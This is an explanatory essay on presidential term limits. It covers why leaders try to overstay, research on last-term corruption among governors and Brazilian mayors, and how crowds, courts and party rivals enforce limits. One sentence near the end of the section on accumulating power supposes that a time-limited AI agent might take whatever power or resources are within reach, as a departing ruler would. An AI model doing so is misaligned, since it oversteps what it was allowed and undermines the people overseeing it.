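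Corrales's finding is about which countries succeeded in relaxing their limits, so it is only indirect evidence about which presidents decide to try. Presidents can use polls to judge their chance of success, so one with 70 percent approval has more reason to try than one with 30 percent, even if both want another term equally.

McKie's later article, which the blog post *Abolishing Term Limits* (2019) quotes at length, extends her study to 221 presidents. She compared abolition, one-term extensions, failed attempts and compliance in a single statistical model. Trends in electoral competition over time predicted these outcomes best. Competition was again weakest where presidents abolished the limit. It was stronger where they gained a one-term extension, and stronger still where their attempt failed.

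McKie's explanation centres on the legislators and judges who have to approve the change. A term limit is insurance for the governing party, because it would also bind a future opposition president. The party has good reason to keep that insurance when the next election could go either way, but little reason when it expects to win for the foreseeable future.

A dominant party can also punish members who refuse to go along, by campaigning against legislators at the next election or dismissing judges. Weak competition therefore gives legislators and judges less to gain from keeping the limit and makes defending it riskier.

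Posner and Young compared the nine African presidents who tried to stay with the nine who left:

| Median for each group | Tried to stay | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of victory in the previous election | 41.5 points | 17.8 points |
| Age when the second term ended | 60 | 66 |
| Foreign aid as a share of GDP | 7.3 percent | 12.1 percent |

The differences were large and in the expected directions. Popular presidents expected to win again, younger ones had more years in which to enjoy office or fear prosecution, and presidents who relied less on aid had less to fear from foreign donors. But with only 18 cases, none was statistically significant. Low aid may also be a result of the attempt to stay, because donors may cut aid after a president announces it. Baturo checked for this in the larger sample by comparing aid at the start of each presidency with average aid over the whole presidency,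 and the results were similar.

Posner and Young also named presidents who had not yet reached their term limits and used each explanation to predict what they would do. Most of these predictions can now be checked against what happened.

- **Popularity:** They expected Rwanda's Paul Kagame, who had won by 91 points, to be more likely to seek another term than Liberia's Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who had come second in the first round of her first election. Kagame had the limit changed in 2015, and Johnson Sirleaf left in 2018.
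- **Aid:** They expected Johnson Sirleaf and Sierra Leone's Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, whose countries relied heavily on aid, to be less likely to try than Cameroon's Paul Biya and Congo-Brazzaville's Denis Sassou-Nguesso, whose countries exported oil. Kabbah left in 2007, while Biya and Sassou-Nguesso both changed their constitutions and stayed.
- **Age:** They expected Biya and Senegal's Abdoulaye Wade, who would be in their eighties, to be more likely to step down than Burkina Faso's Blaise Compaoré or Madagascar's Marc Ravalomanana. Biya won yet another term in 2025 at the age of 92, and Wade ran for a third term at 85. Compaoré tried too, and Ravalomanana lost power in 2009 before his limit came due.

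The explanations based on popularity and aid fit the cases well, while the one based on age fit them badly. But Posner and Young picked only a handful of countries, chosen because they stood at the extremes, so the cases give the first two explanations some support but are far from proving them. We also can't tell from these cases whether aid matters because donors apply pressure or because oil money makes office more valuable, as Baturo's argument would suggest.

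The studies differ on whether a president's popularity or his party's share of seats matters more. Corrales found that approval mattered more. Yet four of the six African presidents who succeeded belonged to parties with more than two-thirds of parliament, and Uganda's Yoweri Museveni, who lacked a supermajority, bought the votes he needed. Malawi's Bakili Muluzi fell three votes short. The difference may be regional. In a Latin American congress with several competitive parties, a popular president can win over legislators from other parties, while in a dominant-party system the governing party's seats may already reflect the president's control.

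Researchers disagree more deeply about motive. If nearly all presidents want to stay, as Corrales's account implies, then opportunity should explain most of the variation. Baturo argues that presidents differ a good deal in how much they want to stay, because some can leave safely and others can't. In the Spanish abstract of her paper, McKie reports that political competition predicted compliance better than presidents' individual attributes did, which favours opportunity. But motive and opportunity are hard to separate with country-level data, because a party that never loses an election can amend the constitution and can also enrich its leader and involve him in crimes he then needs to hide.

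Researchers also disagree about how much formal rules constrain leaders. Posner and Young (2018), in *Term Limits*, argue that these rules now constrain African leaders in ways that were almost unimaginable earlier. Tull (2017) replies that formal institutions in Africa do more to legitimise leaders' power than to constrain it. The record from 1990 to 2005 fits both readings, since none of the nine presidents who tried to stay discarded the constitution, but six of them succeeded through constitutional means.

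### A decision rule

Motive and opportunity can be combined in a simple rule. A leader tries to stay when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > E

where p is the chance of success, S is the value of staying, F is the value of life after a failed attempt and E is the value of leaving on time. The left side is what the leader can expect on average from trying. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest chance of success at which an attempt is worthwhile:

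p = (E − F) / (S − F)

Suppose that staying is worth 100 to a leader, a failed attempt −40 and leaving on time 20. The threshold is then 60/140, so the leader tries to stay if the chance of success is above about 43 percent. These numbers and those in the table below are illustrative, because nobody has measured such values for a real president.

| Situation | S | F | E | Chance of success needed |
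|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | −40 | 20 | 0.43 |
| Immunity or an honoured role after leaving | 100 | −40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| Likely prosecution after leaving | 100 | −40 | −20 | 0.14 |
| Likely prosecution, with harsher treatment after a failed attempt | 100 | −80 | −20 | 0.33 |
| A failed attempt costs little | 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.11 |

Changing only the value of leaving moves the threshold from 14 to 64 percent. Two presidents with the same approval rating and the same number of seats in parliament could therefore make opposite choices. If leaving were as bad as failing, with both at −40, the threshold would fall to zero and any chance of success would justify an attempt.

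The threat of prosecution does not always have such a strong effect, because it may be greater for a leader who tries to stay and fails than for one who leaves. A new government that would have investigated a retiring president for corruption may add charges if the president tried to subvert the constitution. In the fourth row, this added risk raises the threshold from 0.14 to 0.33.

Failed attempts have had very different consequences. Paraguay's Horacio Cartes dropped his amendment in 2017 after protests in which police killed a demonstrator, and he served out his term. In Honduras, soldiers flew Manuel Zelaya out of the country in 2009 after he proposed a referendum on changing the constitution. Zelaya said he could not have benefited, because voters would have chosen his successor on the same day as any later vote on revising the constitution. Niger's Mamadou Tandja got his extension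 in 2009 but lost power in a coup in February 2010, so even an attempt that succeeds legally may not bring the full benefit of staying in office.

Presidents can reduce the risk by testing support before they commit. Kenya's Daniel arap Moi, Mozambique's Joaquim Chissano and Tanzania's Benjamin Mkapa all made early moves towards a third term, then withdrew when they saw how strong the opposition was. If withdrawing early leaves a president only slightly worse off than never having raised the idea, as in the last row, an 11 percent chance of success is enough to justify testing support. These tests may also be how presidents judge their chances as well as McKie's results suggest they do.

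### Why the rule needs a future

S, E and F are the values a leader places on the years after the limit: S if the leader stays in office, E after an orderly exit, and F after a failed attempt to stay. A leader who cared about nothing beyond the last day of the term would set all three to zero. The rule would then read 0 > 0, which is false for every value of p, so the leader would have no reason to try.

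If a leader still cares about what happens after the limit, but only half as much, S, F and E all shrink by half and the threshold stays at 0.43. Caring less starts to matter only when the attempt also brings a loss during the present term, such as money, effort or goodwill. Suppose this loss is 10. The threshold rises to 0.50 for a leader who gives the future full weight and to 0.57 for one who gives it half weight. At one-tenth weight, even certain success is worth only 10, which the loss cancels, while leaving is worth 2, so the leader doesn't try.

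Zelaya's attempt to stay lost him the rest of the term he already had, but an attempt can also bring immediate benefits. Once a president has announced a departure date, officials may stop following orders and start courting possible successors. Baturo notes that some rulers clear the way for another term without intending to serve it, to keep control and help a chosen successor. Azerbaijan's Heydar Aliyev came close to this in 2003, when he removed the constitutional obstacles to a third term while terminally ill and then withdrew in favour of his son. Aliyev clearly cared about what came after him, but a leader who cared only about authority in the final months might do the same. A short horizon therefore removes the motive the rule describes, but not motives that can be satisfied before the limit.

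### Leaders who left although they could have stayed

If success is certain, p equals 1 and the rule reduces to S > E. The consequences of failure no longer matter, so a leader who leaves must value leaving at least as much as staying. George Washington and Nelson Mandela come close to this case. Neither was obeying a term limit, since the American constitution had none when Washington left in 1797 and South Africa's allowed Mandela a second term when he left in 1999.

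Washington had won every electoral vote in both of his elections and could very probably have won a third term. He had wanted to retire in 1792, but colleagues including Alexander Hamilton and Thomas Jefferson persuaded him to serve again. By 1796 he was 64, tired of party conflict and eager to return to his estate. Staying would also have put his extraordinary reputation at risk, since much of it rested on his having given up command of the army at the end of the Revolutionary War.

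Mandela became president at 75 and left at 80. He had said early on that he would serve only one term, and his deputy, Thabo Mbeki, was already running much of the government. Their party, the African National Congress, won about two-thirds of the vote in 1999, so Mandela could expect his programme to continue without him. He had no reason to fear prosecution and could look forward to worldwide admiration. In the rule's terms, S might be 60 and E might be 90, so staying would not be worthwhile even if the attempt were certain to succeed.

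Norms and reputation can affect S, E and p. A president who believes that leaving is right will get less satisfaction from staying, which lowers S, and more from an honourable exit, which raises E. A president who doesn't share that belief may still want the respect that comes with leaving. If other politicians and voters share the belief, they are more likely to resist an attempt to stay, which lowers p even for a leader who doesn't care about the norm.

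Jefferson tried to build such a norm when he declined a third term. He wrote to the Vermont legislature in December 1807 that the presidency would in practice become an office for life if neither the constitution nor custom ended a president's service, and he cited Washington's example. Ulysses Grant sought his party's nomination for a third term in 1880 but didn't get it. Theodore Roosevelt lost when he tried to return in 1912. The custom gave their opponents an argument, although both men also faced divided parties. Franklin Roosevelt was popular enough to win a third term in 1940 despite the custom, with war under way in Europe.

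Baturo suggests that each former leader who goes on to a respectable career may make it easier for the next one to leave. But recognition can come too late to influence the person who receives it. Chissano won a £2.5 million prize in 2007, more than two years after he left office. The prize did not exist before that year, so it could only have influenced later leaders elsewhere.

Reputation can also explain any departure if we assume after the fact that the leader must have valued honour highly, but an explanation of this kind can't predict who will leave. Leaders' own accounts are weak evidence of their motives. Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine said in March 2005 that he had ruled out a third term because he didn't want to make his country a pariah among democracies. The constitutional court had cleared him to run, but he was deeply unpopular after years of scandal and might well have lost. Posner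 and Young say that the nine African presidents who left may have lacked the votes, feared organised opposition, expected to lose the election or thought that obeying the constitution was right, and that the mix of reasons probably differed from one president to the next.

A fairer test would look for presidents who were popular, healthy and politically strong before they decided to leave. Brazil's Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva left at the start of 2011 with approval above 80 percent, after publicly rejecting his supporters' proposals for a third consecutive term. By Corrales's measure, he had an excellent chance of getting one. But his coalition's senate majority was unreliable, and Brazil's limit allowed him to run again after a break. He won in 2022, after he had served time in prison for corruption and the supreme court had annulled his convictions. While he was president, leaving must have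 looked much safer than it turned out to be.

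## Does a fixed term change how leaders behave in office?

Most leaders who reach a term limit leave on time, but the limit may still affect how they govern. Economists have studied this mainly by comparing officials in their last permitted term with officials who can run again. They usually find a modest effect. Officials tax and spend somewhat more when they no longer need votes, and in Brazil they also steal more. There is much weaker evidence on whether a limit stops a leader from building up power over many years.

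### A model with two terms

Robert Barro (1973) and John Ferejohn (1986) gave the standard account of how elections discipline politicians. As *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) summarises it, politicians do things for voters that they would otherwise avoid, because they will win re-election only if their performance exceeds some standard. In later models, politicians differ in honesty or ability, so voters also use elections to choose whom to keep.

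*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2010) sets out a simple model based on work by Timothy Besley. Some mayors are honest and always do what voters want. Others are corrupt, and in each term they get one chance to enrich themselves at the voters' expense, by an amount that varies at random. Voters can see whether policy served them well, but not whether the mayor is honest. After the first term they either keep the mayor or pick an unknown challenger, and the model ends after the second term.

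It is easiest to work backwards. In the last term, a corrupt mayor takes whatever gain is available. Voters foresee this, so at the election they care only about whether the mayor is likely to be honest. Good policy is some evidence of honesty, and they re-elect any mayor who delivered it. A corrupt mayor in the first term must therefore choose between stealing now and behaving well in order to steal later. Behaving well pays when

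r ≤ δ(μ + E)

where r is the gain available now, μ is the average gain to expect next term, E is the value of holding office for its own sake, and δ is the weight the mayor puts on next term.

Suppose half of all candidates are corrupt and the gain from stealing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so that μ is 50. If E is 25 and δ is 0.8, the threshold is 60. Corrupt first-term mayors steal only when the gain exceeds 60, so they behave well 60 percent of the time and take 80 on average when they steal. Out of every 100 new mayors, 50 honest ones and 30 corrupt ones win re-election.

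| Mayor | Share who steal | Average theft, counting honest mayors as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Only one term allowed | 50 percent | 25 |
| First of two terms | 20 percent | 16 |
| Re-elected, in the second of two terms | 37.5 percent | 18.75 |

The hope of re-election reduces average theft from 25 to 16. Re-elected mayors no longer have that hope, but they still steal less than mayors who can serve only one term, because voters have already removed some of the corrupt ones. Comparing second-term mayors with first-term mayors would therefore show a gap of only 2.75, much smaller than the reduction of 9 that the hope of re-election produces.

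This discipline comes entirely from leaders caring about the future. If δ were zero, a corrupt mayor would steal as freely in the first term as in the last.

### American governors

American states are useful for studying this question because their term-limit rules differ and have changed over time. In *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, Besley and Case (1995) used data from 1950 to 1986 to compare governors who could run again with governors who could not. Taxes, spending and other policies responded to a binding limit when the governor was a Democrat. Besley and Case also describe a resulting fiscal cycle in which state income was lower while the limit was binding, and a working-paper version reports effects on minimum wages and workers' compensation. List and Sturm found that electoral incentives strongly affected governors' environmental policies between 1960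 and 2000.

Besley and Case repeated their analysis in 2003 with data up to the mid-1990s and found that the effect on taxes and spending had gradually disappeared. They suspected that a factor missing from their analysis had changed governors' behaviour.

Alt and colleagues argue that the limits had changed since the 1995 study, in which more than half of the term-limited governors could serve only one term. Most of the states with that rule later allowed two terms, and by 2011 only Virginia still had it. As a result, the typical governor in a last term had already won re-election.

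To test this, Alt and colleagues used data from 1950 to 2000 on 14 states that switched from a one-term limit to a two-term limit. They compared governors limited to one term with two other groups, controlling for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and each state's trend over time.

| Compared with governors allowed only one term | First-term governors who could run again | Second-term governors who could not |
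|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | 4.8 percent lower | 4.1 percent lower |
| Taxes per person | 3.9 percent lower | 3.0 percent lower |
| State borrowing cost | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher, not clearly different from zero |

First-term governors who could run again had won the same number of elections as the one-term governors, so the difference between them reflects the incentive to win another term. Second-term governors had no more of this incentive than the one-term governors, but they had survived an election and gained more experience. Alt and colleagues call the difference between these two groups a competence effect, and they can't say how much of it comes from voters removing weak governors and how much from governors learning on the job.

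The two effects are about the same size, so a second-term governor who couldn't run again performed about as well as a first-term governor who could. The difference seemed to vanish because greater competence offset the loss of incentive.

A state might allow a second term because its current governor is good, so reverse causation is a concern. Leaving out the governors who were in office when the rule changed made most of the estimates larger. The spending gap due to incentives rose from 4.8 to 6.5 percent, and the gap in borrowing costs more than doubled.

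A harder problem is whether the measures show how well a governor did. Alt and colleagues treat low taxes and spending as good performance, partly because earlier studies found that voters punish governors for rapid increases in either. Someone who wants better public services might disagree. Economic growth and borrowing costs are less open to this objection.

### Brazilian mayors

Theft is easier to judge than spending, and Brazil created an unusual chance to measure it. A 1997 constitutional amendment allowed mayors to run for a second consecutive term. In 2003 the federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery. Ten to 15 auditors spent about a week in each place, checking accounts, inspecting building works and hearing residents' complaints.

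Ferraz and Finan read the reports on 496 municipalities and added up the money involved in rigged procurement, diversion of funds and inflated invoices. They found at least one such case in 79 percent of the municipalities. In one town, officials posted tenders for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

Second-term mayors lost or stole about 7.4 percent of the audited money. First-term mayors lost or stole 1.9 percentage points less, a difference that Ferraz and Finan put at 27 percent, or about 55,000 US dollars per municipality. With controls for the mayor, municipality, state and audit date, the gap grew to 2.7 percentage points.

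Second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in more than their incentives, so Ferraz and Finan checked several other explanations:

- **Different towns:** Places that re-elect their mayors may tolerate more corruption. Among the 328 municipalities where the incumbent ran again in 2000, Ferraz and Finan used the margin of victory to compare towns where the mayor barely won with towns where the mayor barely lost. The estimated gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, but with so few close elections these estimates are imprecise.
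- **Different abilities:** Skilled politicians may be better at both winning and stealing. When the comparison included only first-term mayors who later won re-election, the gap was 4.0 points.
- **More practice:** Mayors may learn to steal over time. Compared with first-term mayors who had held the job in an earlier period, second-term mayors still stole 3.8 points more.

Ferraz and Finan also counted violations that voters would rarely notice, such as badly stored medicines or a tender with too few bidders. First-term and second-term mayors committed these equally often. If second-term mayors were just more practised at breaking rules, they should have committed more of these violations too. The hope of re-election seems to improve only the conduct that voters can see or infer.

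The gap in theft was 9 points in municipalities without local media, but small in those with local media or a public prosecutor. This may be because mayors who no longer fear the voters still fear exposure or prison.

Brazilian law let these mayors return after sitting out a term, so their political careers were not necessarily over. Only 12 percent of the second-term mayors won the office again in 2008, and 9 percent ran for a higher office. Any hope of returning would have encouraged them to behave better, so the true last-term effect may be somewhat larger than the measured one.

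Researchers have since repeated the comparison with a new set of corruption measures and again found less corruption among mayors who could seek re-election. But different teams' hand-coded datasets correlate only moderately (0.48 to 0.71), so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Results for legislators are more mixed. Alt and colleagues cite several studies of members of the United States Congress who were about to retire. These members voted less often, but the findings conflict on whether they also voted differently.

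### Why weaker discipline can help voters

A corrupt mayor who behaves well to win re-election is hard to tell from an honest one. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that term limits can ease this problem. A limit makes office less valuable, so politicians have less reason to hide their real preferences, and voters can more easily identify those they want to remove. As a result, voters in their model can be better off with a two-term limit than with no limit.

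In the earlier example, suppose a second term were worth only half as much to corrupt mayors, so that the threshold fell from 60 to 30. Average theft in the first term would rise from 16 to 22.75. But more corrupt mayors would reveal themselves, and the honest share of re-elected mayors would rise from 62.5 to 77 percent. Average theft in the next term, including theft by newly elected replacements who face no further election, would fall from 20 to 16.25. With these numbers voters still lose overall, because theft rises by 6.75 and then falls by only 3.75. They could gain overall if the mayors they removed would otherwise do much greater damage in the last term.

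### Hamilton and Jefferson

Alexander Hamilton described the last-term effect in Federalist No. 72 (1788). He argued that a greedy president who knew he had to leave office would grab what he could before he left. The same president might settle for the lawful rewards of office if he could hope to keep them by behaving well. Hamilton also feared that a term limit might lead a president to try to usurp power, would waste experience, and might remove a leader whom the country needed in an emergency.

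According to Ginsburg and colleagues, Gouverneur Morris made a similar argument at the Constitutional Convention, that a single short term would tempt a president to get rich quickly. They point to South Korea, where presidents serve one five-year term and most, as of 2011, had engaged in massive corruption. South Korea alone can't show that the term limit caused the corruption, since we don't know how the same presidents would have behaved if they could have run again.

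Thomas Jefferson took the opposite view. He wrote to James Madison in December 1787 that voters had a power to remove the president every four years "which will not be exercised". If he was right, the hope of re-election would do little to restrain presidents, because they would expect to win anyway. In the two-term example, a corrupt mayor who was sure of re-election would take every gain in both terms, and average theft would be 25 in each.

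Hamilton's argument therefore depends on elections that an incumbent can lose. Brazilian mayors faced such elections, as only about 40 percent had won re-election since the law first allowed it. Ferraz and Finan also found that the difference between first-term and second-term mayors was larger where elections were competitive, which suggests that mayors with a safe lead could steal and still expect to win. McKie found that presidents were most likely to escape their term limits where elections were least competitive. The best evidence that term limits worsen conduct thus comes from places where voters could already remove a bad leader at an election, and it may not apply where incumbents keep winning, as Jefferson feared.

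### Rulers who expect to stay

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that even a ruler who faces no elections has some reason for restraint. He compared a roving bandit, who robs a village and moves on, with a bandit who settles there and takes a share every year. The settled bandit does better by taking less, because people who can keep part of what they produce will go on producing. He may also pay for order and irrigation if these increase the harvest.

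Suppose a village produces 100 units a year. A ruler can take 40 each year without harming production, or take 80 now and cut every later harvest to 20, of which the ruler can take 16. Over one year, plunder yields 80 and restraint yields 40. Over two years, the totals are 96 and 80. Over three years, restraint yields more, with 120 against 112. A ruler who expects to leave or be overthrown within two years will therefore plunder.

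Olson's settled ruler still steals from his subjects, taking as much as he can without reducing production so far that he collects less. The argument is a reason to worry about short horizons, but it does not show that people do well under a ruler for life. It also requires that the ruler feel secure, and breaking a term limit may not make him secure. In the historical data of Ginsburg and colleagues, 20 of the 71 leaders who overstayed later left by irregular means, such as a coup, compared with 21 of the 281 who served until their limit and 35 of the 206 who had no limit.

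These figures suggest that many leaders who overstay have reason to fear losing power suddenly, which by Olson's argument would give them an incentive to take more. They don't prove that overstaying causes coups, since leaders may be more likely to overstay in countries that were already unstable.

### What more years in office do

The accountability model assumes that every term offers the same range of possible gains from corruption, but Bolívar worried that a ruler's power grows with time. A president who has chosen the judges, the generals and the head of the tax office can take more at less risk. If the maximum gain in the earlier example rose from 100 to 300, a corrupt leader who faces no further election would take 150 on average instead of 50, an increase much larger than the last-term effect.

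Nobody has a good estimate of how fast this kind of control grows. Incumbency advantage is easier to measure, but it covers only the effect of being in office on a candidate's vote. Ginsburg and colleagues estimate it at about 10 percent for members of the United States Congress since 1975, while Ferraz and Finan note that it is small or negative in India.

Countries that relaxed their term limits have had different outcomes. Constitutional amendments allowed Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Henrique Cardoso in Brazil to serve second terms, and both eventually handed power to the opposition. Alexander Lukashenko used amendments to consolidate his power in Belarus, and the country stopped being a democracy. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines lawfully won a second term in 1969, declared martial law in 1972, and replaced the constitution with one that let him stay. He ruled until a mass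 uprising in 1986.

Countries where term limits held have often been stable democracies. In Costa Rica, mass protests stopped a president from overstaying in 1889. Only one leader has overstayed since, through an amendment in 1898, and the country became a stable democracy. Venezuelan leaders overstayed five times in the 40 years before 1913, but after democracy returned in 1959, presidents regularly observed their limits until Hugo Chávez changed the rules.

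It is hard to tell from such histories whether keeping term limits protects democracy or whether leaders in democracies are just more likely to keep them. Ginsburg and colleagues found that 15 of 160 leaders who took office in democracies (9 percent) overstayed, compared with 56 of 192 who took office in other regimes (29 percent). Democracy was therefore often weak before anyone broke the limit. In El Salvador, for example, the damage began when Bukele's party replaced the judges, before the court ruled that he could run again. A researcher who compared the country before and after the ruling would wrongly blame the ruling for that damage.

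For a fairer comparison, like the one between Brazilian mayors who barely won and barely lost, researchers could compare countries where an attempt to remove the limit narrowly succeeded with countries where it narrowly failed, and follow their courts, press and elections for several years. But Versteeg and colleagues found only 20 failed attempts since 2000, and many were not close. Failure may also reflect a strong opposition that would have protected democracy anyway.

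### Gathering power and misusing it

A term limit that is upheld reduces how much power one person can accumulate, at least in the sense that it leaves less time to appoint loyalists and weaken rivals. The African leaders who evaded their limits had been in office about three times as long as leaders in countries that upheld them, but it is unknown how much power the extra years added. A limit on one person does not stop a party from accumulating power. In Mexico, one party held the presidency for decades while its presidents changed every six years.

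However, the evidence suggests that leaders who can't run again tend to misuse their existing power somewhat more, although voters may have chosen them more carefully and the press and prosecutors may still restrain them. A country could gain from a term limit even if every president behaved worse in the last term. That depends on how much damage a long-serving president would have done, the effect researchers have measured least.

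A short horizon gives a time-limited AI agent little reason to gather power for later, but the agent might still take whatever is already within reach, as Hamilton's greedy president and Olson's departing ruler would.

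## What makes a term limit hold?

A written term limit depends on people to enforce it. Once a president's last permitted day has passed, soldiers, judges, officials and party colleagues have to stop obeying, and anyone who does so alone takes a serious risk. The limit holds if enough of them expect the others to stop too, or if the president expects them to stop and leaves.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

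The political scientist Barry Weingast analysed this problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. An abuse fails if both groups resist it, but if only one does, the ruler prevails and that group suffers for resisting. The groups have different interests and different ideas of what a ruler may do, so neither can be sure the other will see the same act as an abuse.

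In an invented example, each group loses 3 if a president overstays. If both groups resist, the president leaves and each group loses only 1 from resisting. A group that resists alone still loses the 3, plus 4 in punishment.

| What one group gets | The other group resists | The other group stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | −1 | −7 |
| Stay quiet | −3 | −3 |

If q is the chance that the other group resists, resisting is better when

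−q − 7(1 − q) > −3

which means that q must be above two-thirds. A group that is certain the president has broken the constitution will still stay quiet if it puts the chance of company at only 60 percent. Both groups may be equally angry, and nothing happens.

A bright-line rule raises q. People can argue about whether a government has respected "free expression" or "judicial independence", but anyone with a calendar can see that a president limited to ten years is in the eleventh. Each group knows that the other can see this too.

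Even groups that agree a president has broken a rule may not want to enforce it. If the president gives one group jobs and contracts worth 4, that group gains 1 from the overstay and prefers to stay quiet, even if it is sure the other group will resist. Weingast argues that the favoured group still has a long-term reason to defend limits that protect everyone, because it may be the next victim. McKie's account of term limits as insurance for the governing party follows the same logic and has the same weakness, since a group that expects to stay in favour has little need of insurance.

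### China's two clauses

A president can also change a term limit instead of violating it, as Xi Jinping did in 2018, when China amended its presidential limit but kept the free-speech guarantee that it routinely violates. In 2015, Xi publicly supported free speech online two days after the state prosecuted a citizen over seven social media posts.

In late February 2018 the Chinese Communist Party published a package of constitutional amendments, with the removal of the presidential term limit buried in the middle. The legislature approved the package almost unanimously in March.

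*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* points out that a government can praise free speech while violating it, but can't do the same with a term limit. Xi had the constitution changed even though he was unlikely to meet resistance whether he changed the limit or ignored it. The presidency was also the least powerful of his main posts, and he led the party and the armed forces with no fixed term limit. His choice suggests that even a very secure leader prefers to avoid an obvious breach.

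But the amendment was easy for him to get, so the preference may have been slight. The Chinese case is good evidence that a bright-line rule affects how leaders stay in power, but not that it makes them leave.

### Crowds and courts

Versteeg and her co-authors examined each failed attempt to evade term limits since 2000 and attributed the great majority of the failures to widespread popular resistance. Most of the failed attempts were efforts to amend the constitution, which takes time and happens in public, so opponents know what to oppose and when. The most effective movements brought together groups that seldom cooperate, such as opposition parties, students, trade unions, business owners and clergy.

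National courts, by contrast, stopped only one attempt, in Colombia in 2010. Niger's constitutional court ruled against Mamadou Tandja in 2009, but he stayed past the end of his term anyway. A regional court, which no single president could control, ended the attempt in Guyana. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that people who want to defend a term limit should organise protests and build broad coalitions rather than rely on judges.

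Their evidence for this advice does not show how often resistance works. People resisted in most of the failed attempts, but they also resisted in some cases where the president won. In Cameroon in 2008, a proposal to abolish the limit helped set off riots, and President Paul Biya's forces killed dozens of people. Opposition legislators walked out of the vote, but the amendment passed. A better estimate would compare similar protests across successful and failed attempts, accounting for how much force each government was willing to use.

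Blaise Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso since a coup in 1987, and his last permitted term was due to end in 2015. On 30 October 2014, the legislature planned to vote on an amendment that would let him run again. A smaller party had promised its support, so he seemed to have the votes. Before the vote, crowds stormed the parliament building and set it on fire. Compaoré resigned the next day and fled to Côte d'Ivoire.

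The scheduled vote probably helped Compaoré's opponents coordinate. Everyone who objected knew where and when to gather, and knew that acting after the vote would be too late. His party had also split at the start of the year, when several of his most senior allies left. One of them, Roch Kaboré, won the presidency in 2015.

The crowd enforced the limit, but soldiers shot some of the protesters, and army officers took charge when Compaoré fled. The uprising ended his rule without creating a settled way of replacing presidents, and another group of officers overthrew Kaboré in 2022.

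In Zambia in 2001, Frederick Chiluba's party held 87 percent of the seats in parliament, according to *Holding the Line*, a review by NDI, an American organisation that supports democratic institutions abroad. That is about 131 of the 150 elected seats, far more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. But 59 of the party's legislators pledged to oppose him, which cut his potential support to about 72, less than half.

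Churches, lawyers and women's organisations had formed a joint campaign against a third term. Supporters wore green ribbons and sounded their car horns at agreed times. In the model, these signals raised q, because each objector could see and hear how many others objected. Legislators could also see that voters would back them if they defied the president.

NDI gives a similar explanation for the failure of Olusegun Obasanjo's amendment in Nigeria in 2006 and Bakili Muluzi's in Malawi in 2002. In each country, a large civic coalition made it easier for members of the ruling party to break ranks. NDI works with civic groups, so it might be inclined to give them credit. Some of the Zambian rebels also hoped to succeed Chiluba, but they had wanted his job for years, so ambition alone can't explain why they rebelled when they did.

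Zambia got the same result as Burkina Faso with much less harm. Chiluba finished his term, protesters did not burn down parliament, and the threat of a large movement was enough to change how legislators planned to vote.

Colombia's president, Álvaro Uribe, was very popular, and Congress had passed a law calling a referendum on whether he could seek a third term. The constitutional court struck the law down in February 2010. Uribe accepted the ruling without mass protests having to force him, and his former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won that year's election.

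Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a third term for President Uribe by relying on a doctrine it had developed since 2003, that Congress may amend the constitution but may not replace it. Colombian presidents help choose many of the officials who are supposed to check them, and the constitution staggers those appointments so that one president can't make too many. A third term would have undone this arrangement. Earlier judges on the court had allowed Uribe's second term because they thought two terms in a row did not threaten the separation of powers.

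Some legal scholars see the ruling as proof that courts can protect a democracy. Samuel Issacharoff, whom Versteeg and colleagues quote, called it a "tremendous achievement" that saved Colombia from one-man rule. David Landau wrote that it averted a significant erosion of democracy.

Courts have only one clear success, but counting rulings probably understates their effect. A president who expects to lose in court may never try to evade the limit, so an effective court may leave no failed attempt to count. Presidents also work to control judges. Bukele's party hurried to replace El Salvador's constitutional judges, which would have been pointless if independent judges could not have obstructed him.

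A ruling can also help other people coordinate. Uribe had an army and millions of supporters, and the court had no force of its own. But after it ruled, legislators, officials and foreign governments would all have recognised another run as open defiance. In Niger, the ruling against Tandja did not stop him, but it left little doubt that he was breaking the law, and officers removed him within months.

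The same mechanism helps a president who controls the court. When judges declare an overstay lawful, each potential opponent has reason to doubt that others will resist. A country that relies on judges to protect its term limit therefore also needs to keep them independent of the president.

### Rivals who want their turn

Senior members of the president's own party can also enforce a limit, and they have more influence over the outcome than citizens do and, in many cases, more to gain. The political scientist Milan Svolik argues that term limits can stabilise even an authoritarian regime, because ambitious politicians can expect to compete for the top job without waiting for the leader to die. Anne Meng, one of Versteeg's co-authors, adds that rivals without that prospect may turn to coups and rebellions instead.

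Rotation can greatly improve a senior politician's chance of becoming president. Suppose a party has five leading figures with equal chances of the presidency, which changes hands every six years. Over 18 years, each has a 49 percent chance of getting it at least once. If the sitting president stays throughout, that chance falls to zero. With 20 contenders, rotation would give each only a 14 percent chance, and a secure cabinet post might look more attractive than a fight over the term limit. The strongest defenders of rotation are therefore a small group near the top.

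A leader can prevent such a group from forming. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* describes Sékou Touré's Guinea, where the constitution had no term limit or clear succession procedure. Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister out of his cabinet for more than half his time in office, which kept potential rivals weak and encouraged the belief that nobody could replace him. When he died in 1984, the army seized power within days.

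Mexico is the best-known example of the opposite arrangement. Its 1910 revolution began as a revolt against the repeated re-election of Porfirio Díaz, and the constitution of 1917 barred presidents from serving again. In 1927 supporters of a former president, Álvaro Obregón, had the ban loosened so that he could return after a break. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office. Another former president, Plutarco Elías Calles, then dominated three weaker presidents from behind the scenes. Mexico restored the lifetime ban in 1933, and in 1936 President Lázaro Cárdenas ended Calles's influence by exiling him.

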